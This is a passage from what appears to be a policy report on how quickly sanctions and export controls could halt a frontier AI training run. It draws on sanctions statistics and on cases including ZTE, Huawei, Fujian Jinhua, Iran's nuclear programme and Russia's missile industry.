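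The data do not show that threats are more likely to work than sanctions. But threats can work sooner, since about 45 percent of the successes in TIES came before the coalition had imposed anything. If threats under a halt agreement succeeded at even the lower rate of 23 percent, they would prevent some forbidden runs without the wait for sanctions to cause losses.

Bapat and colleagues took eighteen factors that earlier researchers had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, more than 262,000 in all. Only high costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions. Morgan and colleagues find that targets at least partly gave in to 51 percent of multilateral efforts, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones. Coalitions may form more easily against weak targets or for popular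 causes, so cooperation probably does not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is encouraging for a halt agreement, which would begin with a coalition and probably an institution of its own.

### Whether sanctions that last longer are less likely to work

If sanctions rarely succeed after their first year, a coalition that fails in that year may not get another chance. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, combined estimates from 37 studies, 15 of which examined duration. On average, the studies reported that longer sanctions were considerably less likely to succeed. After correcting for journals' preference for striking results and for differences in method, they found a much weaker relationship, with a coefficient of −0.012.

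The studies used different statistical models, so this number has no single interpretation. If it is the effect of one more year in a logistic regression, the model behind most of the duration estimates, each additional year lowers the odds of success by about 1.2 percent. At that rate, ten more years would lower a sanction's chance of success from 33 percent to 31 percent. An earlier analysis of 73 estimates from 13 studies, Kimararungu's *The effectiveness of duration on the success of economic sanctions* (2018), found no genuine effect at first, but found a negative one after controlling for how the studies were designed.

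Demena and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions need to be swift and unexpected to have the most impact. The duration data are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. They measure how long sanctions stayed in force, not how quickly governments adopted them or how quickly they did harm. The coalition also usually lifts sanctions once the target gives way, so successful sanctions would tend to be shorter than failed ones that stayed in force, even if speed made no difference.

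The studies are also not fully independent of one another. About 84 percent of the duration estimates come from the Hufbauer data, so any errors in its dates affect most of this research.

Duration models avoid part of the problem. They estimate the chance that sanctions end in a given period, provided they have lasted until then, and can treat success and abandonment as separate outcomes. The Hufbauer figures allow a simple version. Suppose that a coalition imposes 100 sanctions and a third of them eventually succeed:

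| Period | Still in force at the start | Succeed | Fail | Chance of success in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 14 | 11 | 14 percent |
| Second year | 75 | 5 | 4 | 6 percent |
| Later | 66 | 15 | 51 | 23 percent, over many years |

Sanctions are more than twice as likely to succeed in their first year as in their second, as one would expect if some targets thought the coalition was bluffing and gave way when they saw that it was not. Sanctions still in place after a year without success have about a 26 percent chance of succeeding eventually. A coalition trying to stop a programme that needs many years would have reason to continue, but one trying to stop a single training run would not have that much time.

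### A rough base rate for a training run

The first row of that table gives a starting estimate for how often sanctions succeed within a year:

1/3 × 0.41 ≈ 14 percent.

This depends on the overall success rate, which researchers disagree about. The table below applies the Hufbauer timing to several other rates. The lowest comes from the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that nearly all the successes in the Hufbauer data had other causes. Besedeš and colleagues cite the rate for UN targeted sanctions. Djankov and Su cite the rate for the Global Sanctions Data Base, which Felbermayr and colleagues review. The rate in the last row is a deliberately optimistic assumption.

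| Source of the success rate | Sanctions that succeed | Succeed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pape's reading of the Hufbauer data | About 5 percent | 2 percent |
| UN targeted sanctions | 22 percent | 9 percent |
| Hufbauer data and Global Sanctions Data Base | About 33 percent | 14 percent |
| Imposed sanctions in TIES | 37 percent | 15 percent |
| A strong coalition (assumption) | 50 percent | 21 percent |

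In the nine-month example, the coalition has seven months left when it freezes the developer's assets. If first-year successes are spread evenly over the year, the 14 percent becomes about 8 percent. With a four-month run and a freeze at the end of month two, it falls to about 2 percent. Successes may well be more common in the first few months, which would make these estimates too low, but the estimates could exceed 14 percent only with a higher success rate or faster compliance than in the Hufbauer data.

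The base rate is probably too high for a strategic AI programme, because most past sanctions had different kinds of aims, such as freeing prisoners, opening markets, improving human rights and ending wars. In their review of earlier research, Besedeš and colleagues report that sanctions work best when the goal is modest, the target is politically unstable and economically weak, and the two sides have close economic ties. A large state that saw advanced AI as vital to its security would meet few of these conditions.

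Datasets also count some outcomes as successes that would not stop a training run in time. In TIES, a third of the successes are negotiated settlements, and the rest include partial concessions. A case might count as a success if the government agreed in the third month to discuss inspections but kept its chips running. It might also count if the government finished its run in month nine and promised in month ten not to start another, since the coders look for a change of policy regardless of whether it came in time.

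Djankov and Su argue that sanctions are effective only when the sender can measure its goal well. This would favour a halt agreement, because it may be easier to verify whether a large data centre is training a model than whether a country has become more democratic. But their regressions relate sanctions to conditions in the target country before the sanctions, so they are better evidence of which countries attract sanctions than of what the sanctions achieve.

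The base rate could be too low for a small state. A coalition led by the United States and China could cut it off from far more of the world's banks than most past senders could, and a weak government might gain little from a model no better than those the members already had. Such a coalition could also impose sanctions quickly. Van Bergeijk notes that the UN imposed nearly watertight sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But a training run, unlike an invasion, may go unnoticed for months. The statistics start only at the first threat or sanction, so they don't measure that part of the detection and decision delay.

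The success rates also do not measure denial properly. TIES covers measures meant to persuade a government to change its policy, and the Hufbauer scores likewise depend on whether the policy changed. If a government refused to give in but its leading AI developer had to stop because it lacked a part or a cloud provider, the sanctions could count as a failure in both datasets.

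## Companies cut off by the United States: ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Cutting a company off can work much faster than the statistics on sanctions against governments suggest. In 2018 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE stopped its main operations 24 days after the United States banned it from buying American parts. Later that year the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua began losing its foreign engineers on the day it learned it would be added to the Entity List. But Huawei, which makes phones, network equipment and chips, kept growing for more than a year after it was added to the list. In all three cases the United States mainly cut off goods and technical help, and the companies could still use their money.

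### ZTE: from ban to halt in 24 days

ZTE had supplied networks to Iran and equipment to North Korea in breach of American rules. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $892 million and accepted a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended on condition that ZTE committed no more violations. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* quotes a letter in which ZTE wrote that the ban "would effectively destroy the Company". Yet ZTE had lied to BIS about punishing the employees involved, and had paid all but one of them their bonuses.

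BIS asked ZTE for proof of the punishments on 2 February 2018. On 13 March it gave notice that it might activate the ban, and on 15 April it did. ZTE therefore had 33 days of formal warning, but it doesn't seem to have stockpiled much. On 9 May it announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Chan, 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*). According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), ZTE had essentially run out of inventory and could not replace American components such as Qualcomm's processors and Lumentum's optical chips. American suppliers provided about 60 percent of the materials and components for its phones, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce lifts ZTE export ban*.

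ZTE said it still had enough cash. TechCentral reported that the company was spending an estimated 80 to 100 million yuan a day (roughly $13 million to $16 million) while most of its 75,000 employees sat idle. At that rate it might eventually have run short of money, but the lack of parts halted its operations first.

BIS approved a settlement on 8 June, 54 days after the ban began. ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. The Commerce Department announced the end of the ban in July, shortly after the last payment (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). By late August ZTE's chairman was telling shareholders that the company was "back on track" (Barrett, *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem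 Remains*, 2018). ZTE lost 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) over the year, about as much as the fine, but returned to profit in the fourth quarter (Jiang, *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound*, 2019).

A compliance delay of 54 days would be short enough to stop many training runs. But ZTE could go back to making the same products once it had given up money and managers, whereas a government that had to abandon a strategic AI project would lose far more. The United States was also keen to settle. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the deal followed talks between President Trump and the Chinese government, and Trump had described reconsidering the penalties as a favour to Xi Jinping. While ZTE was meeting the terms, BIS allowed limited support for its existing networks and phones, which spared its customers some of the disruption.

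The delay before the ban was much longer. In a 2011 memorandum, ZTE's lawyers had set out how to evade the export rules, and by August 2014 the company was misleading American investigators in meetings. The first penalty came in March 2017. Investigators of a secret training run would have to work far faster, even if sanctions then took effect within weeks.

### Fujian Jinhua: a plant that needed its suppliers' engineers

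Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a $5.65 billion plant in south-eastern China to make DRAM, the working memory of computers. Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that it had hired about 1,000 people in a little over two years and built a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. Its equipment came mainly from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was its research partner and had sent about 300 engineers.

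The United States announced Fujian Jinhua's Entity List entry on Monday 29 October 2018, and it took effect the next day. Applied Materials' staff packed up and left on the day of the announcement. By 1 November UMC had said it would suspend the research partnership, as Caixin's *Taiwan Chipmaker Halts Partnership With Mainland Peer Under U.S. Ban* (2018) reported. More than 200 of UMC's engineers had returned to Taiwan by early 2019. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* relayed a report that imported materials would run out and production would stop by March, about five months after the listing.

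The United States acted late. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gave as one reason for the listing that the plant was "nearing completion". The listing still came in time because Jinhua needed outside help to turn a pilot line into a working factory, and state money was of little use once the people who understood the machines had gone home.

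The listing may not have been UMC's only reason for leaving. The American memory maker Micron alleged that new employees had brought stolen Micron technology to UMC and that the technology had ended up at Jinhua. UMC therefore had legal reasons to end the partnership, and a foreign partner without such problems might have stayed longer.

### Huawei: a year's warning and a large stock

Huawei had seen what happened to ZTE and was already stocking up on chips when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) reports that Huawei's stock of chips and other components grew by 73.4 percent in 2019, to 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion), while its revenue grew by 19.1 percent.

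The listing also left a large gap. American companies needed a licence to sell to Huawei, but Huawei could still design its own chips with American software and have them made abroad on American machines, mostly by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. On 15 May 2020, a year after the listing, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule to close this gap. Chips already in production could still reach Huawei for 120 days, and analysts told Caixin that Huawei had placed extra orders in advance. In August the United States extended the rule to foreign-made chips that Huawei had not designed, if their makers used American technology.

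Stockpiling cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2021). How long the stock lasted depended on the product. Analysts expected it to last until the end of 2020, but in March 2021 Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had bought enough for two years and could supply its corporate customers, according to Cha's *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"*. Mobile base stations are replaced less often than phones, so their chips go out of date more slowly. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Huawei had used up its own phone chips by the third quarter of 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). TSMC's deliveries had ended two years earlier.

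Huawei's sales began to fall long before it ran out of chips. Revenue growth slowed from 23 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to 3.7 percent in the third, and in the fourth quarter revenue fell by 11 percent, the first quarterly fall on record, according to TechCentral's *Huawei warns of supply chain disruption after growth evaporates* (2021). In 2021 as a whole, revenue fell by 29 percent. TechNode (2022) reported that the consumer business, which includes phones, lost half its revenue, but sales to telecoms operators fell by only 7 percent and Huawei's net profit rose by 76 percent. A company can raise its profit for a year by selling parts of itself, so the rise is weak evidence of long-term health, but Huawei was clearly not close to collapse.

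In August 2023, almost three years after it lost access to TSMC, Huawei brought back its own phone processors, now made in China. Its revenue reached 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, and it spent more than a fifth of that on research and development, according to Huawei (2026). Revenue was still slightly below the 2020 record of 891 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026).

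### Huawei's AI chips in 2026

Huawei's AI chips have similarly depended on foreign memory and unfinished chips, which the company stockpiled and smuggled in large amounts in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined processors made by TSMC with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. HBM is stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. In Epoch AI's model, the rest of the stockpile runs out in 2026.

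Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. At Nvidia's 2026 volume, 1 percent would equal about 230,000 H100s a year, more than twice the number in the earlier example of a 90-day run. Losing all foreign memory would leave China far behind the frontier but wouldn't prevent it from equipping a large training site.

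Even the estimate for Chinese memory may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

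The existing stock of chips matters most for a single training run, because new ones take months to make. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of production to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Chinese government ordered extra chips on the day sanctions began, a typical frontier run would be over before they arrived. Many of the chips are also poorly suited to training. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly to process users' requests, and leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

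### Why some companies stopped sooner

The table compares the three companies, using Huawei's phone business because the controls hurt it most.

| | ZTE | Fujian Jinhua | Huawei's phone business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | 33 days | None | A year from listing to the 2020 rule, then 120 days |
| Needed from abroad | American chips and other parts | Equipment, materials and engineers | Processors made by TSMC |
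| Stock in hand | Under a month | A few months of materials | About two years of its own processors |
| First clear loss | Within a month | On the day of the announcement | Five to seven months after the 2020 rule |
| Halt | After 24 days | Expected after about five months | None, but revenue halved in 2021 |
| Recovery | Ban ended after three months | None by early 2019 | Own processors returned after three years |

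If a company holds a stock *I* of its scarcest part and uses *u* of it each month, a complete cut-off stops production after about

*I*/*u* months.

ZTE's stock lasted less than a month. Huawei had a larger stock (*I*) and could reduce the rate at which it used chips (*u*) by making fewer phones and keeping chips for products that needed them more. That is partly why its stock lasted so long while its sales fell so far.

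This formula doesn't apply to services such as engineers' visits, because a company can't stockpile them. Jinhua had enough materials for several months, but it lost its suppliers' help immediately. Cutting off foreign help therefore works faster than cutting off foreign parts, at least until the target's own staff have learned to do the work.

Advance warning helps a company only if it uses the time to stockpile. ZTE had been under a suspended ban for over a year but still had few parts in store, perhaps because it didn't expect BIS to discover its lie. Huawei did stockpile, but it could afford to tie up $23.5 billion in components, which a small company with the same notice could not have done.

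The Chinese government helped ZTE most through diplomacy, which brought relief within weeks. Replacing foreign technology took far longer. State backing did not keep Jinhua's production on schedule, and Huawei took almost three years to get new phone processors from Chinese factories.

Cut-offs probably work more slowly in most cases than they did in these. ZTE and Jinhua became famous because the damage was severe, and both depended heavily on American technology. A developer that bought most of its equipment from Chinese suppliers would be less exposed.

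### When banks and investors reacted instead

Purely financial measures can destroy a bank even faster than a parts ban can stop a factory. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, of money laundering and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts in the United States. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On 23 February the European Central Bank judged that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and on 26 February its shareholders decided to wind it up, although the US measure was still only a proposal.

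ABLV failed so quickly because its customers could demand their money back at any time. An industrial company's assets are harder to withdraw. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal on 6 April 2018, its Hong Kong shares lost about half their value on the next trading day, but its smelters kept working. Within weeks, the US Treasury said it would offer relief if the businessman Oleg Deripaska gave up control of the company. He did so, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, almost ten months after imposing them.

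The Russian oil company Lukoil also responded to sanctions with a quick decision that it was slow to complete. The United States sanctioned it on 22 October 2025, and within a week Lukoil announced that it would sell its foreign business. More than a year later it had not completed a sale. A deal with the American investment firm Carlyle lapsed in late July 2026 without the US Treasury's approval, according to the Russian news report *Соглашение «ЛУКОЙЛа» с Carlyle о продаже активов утратило силу* (РБК, 2026). Церковный (2026) reported in *Минфин США продлил лицензию на переговоры о продаже зарубежных активов "Лукойла"* that on 19 November the Treasury again extended its permission for sale talks, until 19 December.

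The sale needed American approval, so the delay is not evidence that Lukoil resisted. But it shows that a target can agree to a costly step within days and still be unable to carry it out for months. A developer can pause a training run much more easily than an oil company can sell refineries, so the demand to stop training would avoid this problem.

A full asset freeze would also have stopped ZTE's American suppliers, because US persons may not trade with a blocked company. ZTE's halt is therefore reasonable evidence of what a freeze could do to a company that relies on American parts. It is weaker evidence for a company like Huawei, whose most important supplier, TSMC, was Taiwanese. The 2020 rule applied to TSMC because TSMC used American machines, but a freeze would have needed the threat of secondary sanctions to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

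### What a frontier developer has in common with them

A developer training on its own installed chips is much less exposed to a cut-off than ZTE was, because a training run reuses the same chips, while a phone maker uses up a processor with every phone it sells. Nearly all of the developer's chips would still be working 90 days after a cut-off as complete as ZTE's, although a broken cooling pump with no spare could cause a similar stoppage. A developer that rents its computing abroad is more exposed than ZTE was, because it has no stock to draw on.

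Jinhua is the best comparison for a developer whose data centre is still under construction. The developer may need foreign engineers to install and test the site's power, cooling and networks. Sanctions during construction could delay the first training run by months, even if the developer had already paid for its chips. The developer would be much less vulnerable once its own staff could operate the finished site.

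A large Chinese developer is more like Huawei. It has had years of warning and a big domestic market, and its government would probably help it find chips. Huawei's history suggests that a cut-off would do little to stop such a developer's current training run but could hold back its later models for years.

The financial cases are most relevant to how a developer pays for its work. A developer that relied on loans repayable on demand could face a run by its lenders, as ABLV did with its depositors. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot demand that the company return money it has already spent on chips. A developer with data centres at home and abroad might, like Lukoil, be unable to use or sell its foreign sites freely while its domestic ones kept running.

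## Weapons programmes under sanctions: Iran, Iraq, Russia, India and Pakistan

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013, almost seven years after the first UN sanctions. In that time the number of centrifuges at its main enrichment plant grew from a few hundred to more than 15,000. ZTE, whose business was phones and network equipment, gave way after 54 days, but governments have held out much longer over weapons they consider vital to their security, and some never gave way.

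### Iran from 2006 to 2015

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. A country's breakout time is how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* explains how to estimate it. Let *n* be the number of centrifuges running and *s* the work each one does in a year, measured in separative work units. If a bomb's worth of uranium takes *W* units, the breakout time is

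12*W*/(*ns*) months.

Iran's first-generation centrifuges each produced about 0.79 units a year. *W* is about 4,000 starting from natural uranium but only 955 starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, so most of the work is done before a country does anything that looks like making a bomb. With 9,000 centrifuges and a large enough stock of 3.5 percent uranium, the breakout time is 1.6 months.

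The table applies this formula to the Wisconsin Project's counts, taken from inspectors' reports, of centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. The dates of the sanctions are from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023). Iran did not have enough uranium enriched to 3.5 percent for one bomb until about February 2009, so the 2007 estimate starts from natural uranium.

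| Date | Latest sanctions | First-generation centrifuges running | Installed | Highest enrichment | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | UN ban on nuclear technology and first asset freezes (December 2006) | 0 | 656 | 3.5 percent | None possible at this plant |
| November 2007 | Second UN round (March 2007) | 2,952 | 2,952 | 3.5 percent | 21 months |
| February 2009 | Third UN round (March 2008) | 3,936 | 5,904 | 3.5 percent | 3.7 months |
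| November 2010 | UN, US and EU measures covering arms, energy and finance (June and July 2010) | 4,816 | 8,426 | 20 percent | 3.0 months |
| November 2012 | US penalties for banks dealing with Iran's central bank (law of December 2011) and EU oil ban (July 2012) | 9,156 | 10,414 | 20 percent | 1.6 months |
| November 2013 | Interim deal | 8,800 | 15,420 | 20 percent | 1.6 months |

These breakout times are theoretical. The older machines may have worked less well than the 2015 figure implies, and Iran would have needed time to rearrange its centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* puts the usual estimate around the time of the interim deal at two to three months. Iran's breakout time still clearly fell from almost two years to a few months before the heaviest financial sanctions began, and then halved while they were in force.

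Iran added centrifuges fastest in the year after the EU stopped buying its oil. Between August 2012 and August 2013, the number installed at Natanz rose from about 9,400 to 15,400, although oil revenue had halved since 2010. Iran left nearly all the new machines idle, so it may have installed them partly to bargain with. It installed almost none between August and November 2013, after Hassan Rouhani became president and called for serious negotiations.

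Drezner, in *How not to sanction*, credits the financial sanctions that began in 2010 with contributing directly to the final nuclear deal of 2015. If so, the compliance delay up to the interim deal was about three years and five months. But the coalition had also changed its position. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, whereas the 2015 deal let it keep 5,060 centrifuges running. Drezner adds that the Obama administration had signalled it no longer sought to overthrow the Iranian government. The sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the coalition did not get what it had first demanded.

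Sanctions also slowed some of the work. Iran could not make enough high-quality carbon fibre or maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, and had to buy them through smugglers. According to the Arms Control Association, this held back centrifuge production. Iran had designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges and had installed roughly a third of that number by the interim deal. In 2004 it began building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs, but it had still not finished the reactor in 2013, partly because sanctions kept it from getting materials. In both cases Iran lacked goods that export controls covered, while its government could evidently still find the money.

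Pressure had worked much faster before the UN imposed any sanctions on Iran. In September 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and Iran agreed within six weeks. It backed out the next year, agreed again in November 2004 to avoid being referred to the Security Council, and restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. The United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March 2003, so Iran may have feared an attack more than sanctions. A pause of similar length would be more useful against a training run if the coalition used it to remove the chips.

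### Iran from 2018 to 2026

The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time to a year. On 8 May 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and restored its sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran's losses were quick and severe. Drezner reports that its oil exports fell from over two million barrels a day in mid-2017 to under 300,000 by mid-2020.

Iran kept to the deal for more than a year and then broke its limits one after another. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing the stockpile limits. In July it announced that it would also exceed the enrichment limit, and inspectors confirmed that it was breaking some of the limits. In January 2020 it renounced all the operational limits. The table combines figures from Drezner, the Quincy Institute's *Costly Adaptation, Not Capitulation*, Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran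 and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Date | Sanctions and attacks | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Nuclear deal in force | About 6,000 | 3.67 percent | 1 year |
| January 2020 | US sanctions since May 2018 | Limit renounced | 4.5 percent | Falling |
| March 2022 | US sanctions continue | Still growing | 60 percent | About 1 week |
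| May 2025 | US sanctions continue | About 22,000 | 60 percent | Probably under 1 week |
| November 2026 | Strikes in June 2025 and from February 2026; UN sanctions back since September 2025 | Most destroyed or damaged | No known enrichment | Unclear |

Iran cut its breakout time from a year to a week in less than three years, while under some of the harshest financial sanctions any country had faced. Much of the gain came from better centrifuges. At the low end of Iran Watch's estimates, the centrifuges running in May 2025 could do about 54,000 separative work units a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 allowed under the 2015 deal.

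The sanctions may have sped the programme up. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy with Iran, argues that Iran expanded enrichment to deter further pressure and gain bargaining power. American demands also gave Iran little reason to stop. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve conditions for lifting the sanctions, eight of which had nothing to do with nuclear work, and Iranian leaders concluded that the real aim was to remove them from power. A halt coalition could avoid this mistake by demanding only an end to the training run, but its members would have to resist adding demands about their other grievances.

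Iran also learned to pay for imports without Western banks. It linked its interbank messaging system to Russia's and settled oil sales through China's Bank of Kunlun. In 2024 it used about $8.4 billion of oil revenue to pay Chinese companies for building infrastructure through a barter arrangement. That sum is almost three times the price of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, though a seller would have to agree to such an arrangement.

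Years of sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all but one of its enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

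Yet the bombing set Iran back less than the damage suggests. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and afterwards that it would need a year. These estimates include building the bomb as well as producing its uranium, so they are much longer than the breakout time. The one-year estimate did not change after the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, mostly hitting conventional forces. One likely reason is that the uranium Iran had already enriched survived. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, but it has been unable to check since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear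 agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The UN sanctions on Iran returned only after the June 2025 strikes. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany declared that Iran was breaking the 2015 deal, which started a process that China and Russia could not veto, and the sanctions returned a month later (860 AM The Answer, *Long, fraught timeline of Iran nuclear tensions*). The legal procedure was fast, but it began more than six years after Iran first broke the deal's limits. China and Russia urged other countries to ignore the restored sanctions.

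It is hard to credit these sanctions with anything so far. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but bombs had wrecked the plants it would have used. As of November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. The only agreement since these sanctions were imposed is a June 2026 memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. It followed another war and eased some sanctions in return.

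### Iraq after 1990

Iraq is the strongest evidence that a coalition can deny a government weapons for years without its consent. The UN imposed a near-total embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The embargo failed as coercion. Drezner reports estimates that it halved Iraq's economy, yet Saddam Hussein gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an American-led army drove his troops out in early 1991.

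The Security Council then kept the embargo in place until Iraq accounted for its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Inspectors found and destroyed much of what the war had left. By 2003 the embargo had cost Iraq $175 billion to $250 billion in lost oil revenue, or roughly $14 billion to $20 billion a year. The political scientists George Lopez and David Cortright, whom Drezner quotes, concluded in 2004 that sanctions had blocked imports of vital materials and technology and prevented Iraq from rebuilding its defences. After the American invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had abandoned its programmes during the 1990s.

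Inspections alone cannot explain this, because the inspectors were absent from December 1998 to November 2002 and Iraq still did not rebuild the programmes. It may have held back partly for fear of more bombing after the American and British strikes of December 1998, but a shortage of money and equipment was probably a large part of the reason.

Three circumstances made denial easier against Iraq than it would be against most countries. Every UN member had a legal duty to apply the embargo. Iraq earned nearly all its foreign currency from oil, which is hard to export secretly in large amounts. War and inspections had removed most of its equipment, so it had to start again from very little. An AI developer would be in a comparable position only if the coalition had first taken away its chips. Sanctions could then stop it from buying more for a long time.

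The coalition also failed to recognise its success. Saddam Hussein wanted Iraq's neighbours to believe that he still had the weapons, so he never proved that he had given them up. Officials took each intercepted shipment as a sign that sanctions were failing, when it was evidence that they were working. By late 2002 the Bush administration had lost faith in the embargo, and it invaded Iraq in March 2003. A coalition that cannot see inside a non-member's data centres might likewise abandon sanctions that are working.

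### Russia since 2022

When severe sanctions began, Russia had far more resources than Iraq, including large arms factories, stocks of missiles and components, and eight years' experience of milder sanctions. Drezner notes that after annexing Crimea in 2014, the Russian government more than doubled its hard-currency reserves to prepare for further sanctions.

The restrictions of February 2022 still hurt Russia's arms industry at first. American officials told the New York Times in September 2023 that Russia had to slow missile production sharply for at least six months, but that output was picking up again by the end of 2022. Imports of foreign components also fell and then recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses, such as chips and navigation equipment, were only about 10 percent below their level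 before the sanctions. Traders in China, Hong Kong and Turkey had replaced many of the direct sellers.

Missile output then rose well above its pre-war level:

| Missile | Earlier output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | About 5 a month in 2021 | More than 30 a month in 2023 |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | About 6 a month in early 2023, with some 50 in stock | 60 to 70 a month in mid-2025 |

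The last figure is from Ukraine's military intelligence and the others are from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Neither can count missiles inside Russian factories, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But Russia fired so many missiles in these years that its output almost certainly rose. Without sanctions it might have risen faster, since the government was spending heavily on arms and keeping factories open around the clock.

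In December 2023 the United States added a purely financial threat, to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks reacted within weeks, as they had to the SWIFT exclusions of 2022, and many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, China's exports to Russia of the goods Western governments most wanted to restrict fell from over $600 million in December to around $300 million a month in early 2024. December was an unusually high month, so the true effect was smaller than a half, and Russia's missile output kept rising.

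A six-month slowdown would last longer than a typical frontier training run. But missile factories need new chips to keep producing, as ZTE did, whereas a data centre can keep running on the chips it has. The Russian case is closest to that of a developer still buying equipment for its site, which might lose half a year before it found new suppliers.

### India and Pakistan in 1998

The United States punished India and Pakistan only after they had shown that their weapons worked. India tested nuclear devices on 11 May 1998. American law left President Clinton little choice about the response, and he took only two days to cut off most aid, arms sales, government credits and American bank loans to the Indian government. Pakistan saw the sanctions on India and still tested its own devices on 28 May.

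Pakistan was much the poorer of the two and suffered more. It froze foreign-currency bank accounts on the day of its first test, and by the autumn it was close to defaulting on its debts. Its weakness helped to bring relief, because the United States did not want a nuclear-armed country to collapse. American farmers also wanted to keep selling it wheat. The easing came in stages:

| Date | Step | Time since India's first test |
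|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Congress exempts credits for farm exports | 2 months |
| October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive most of the sanctions | 5 months |
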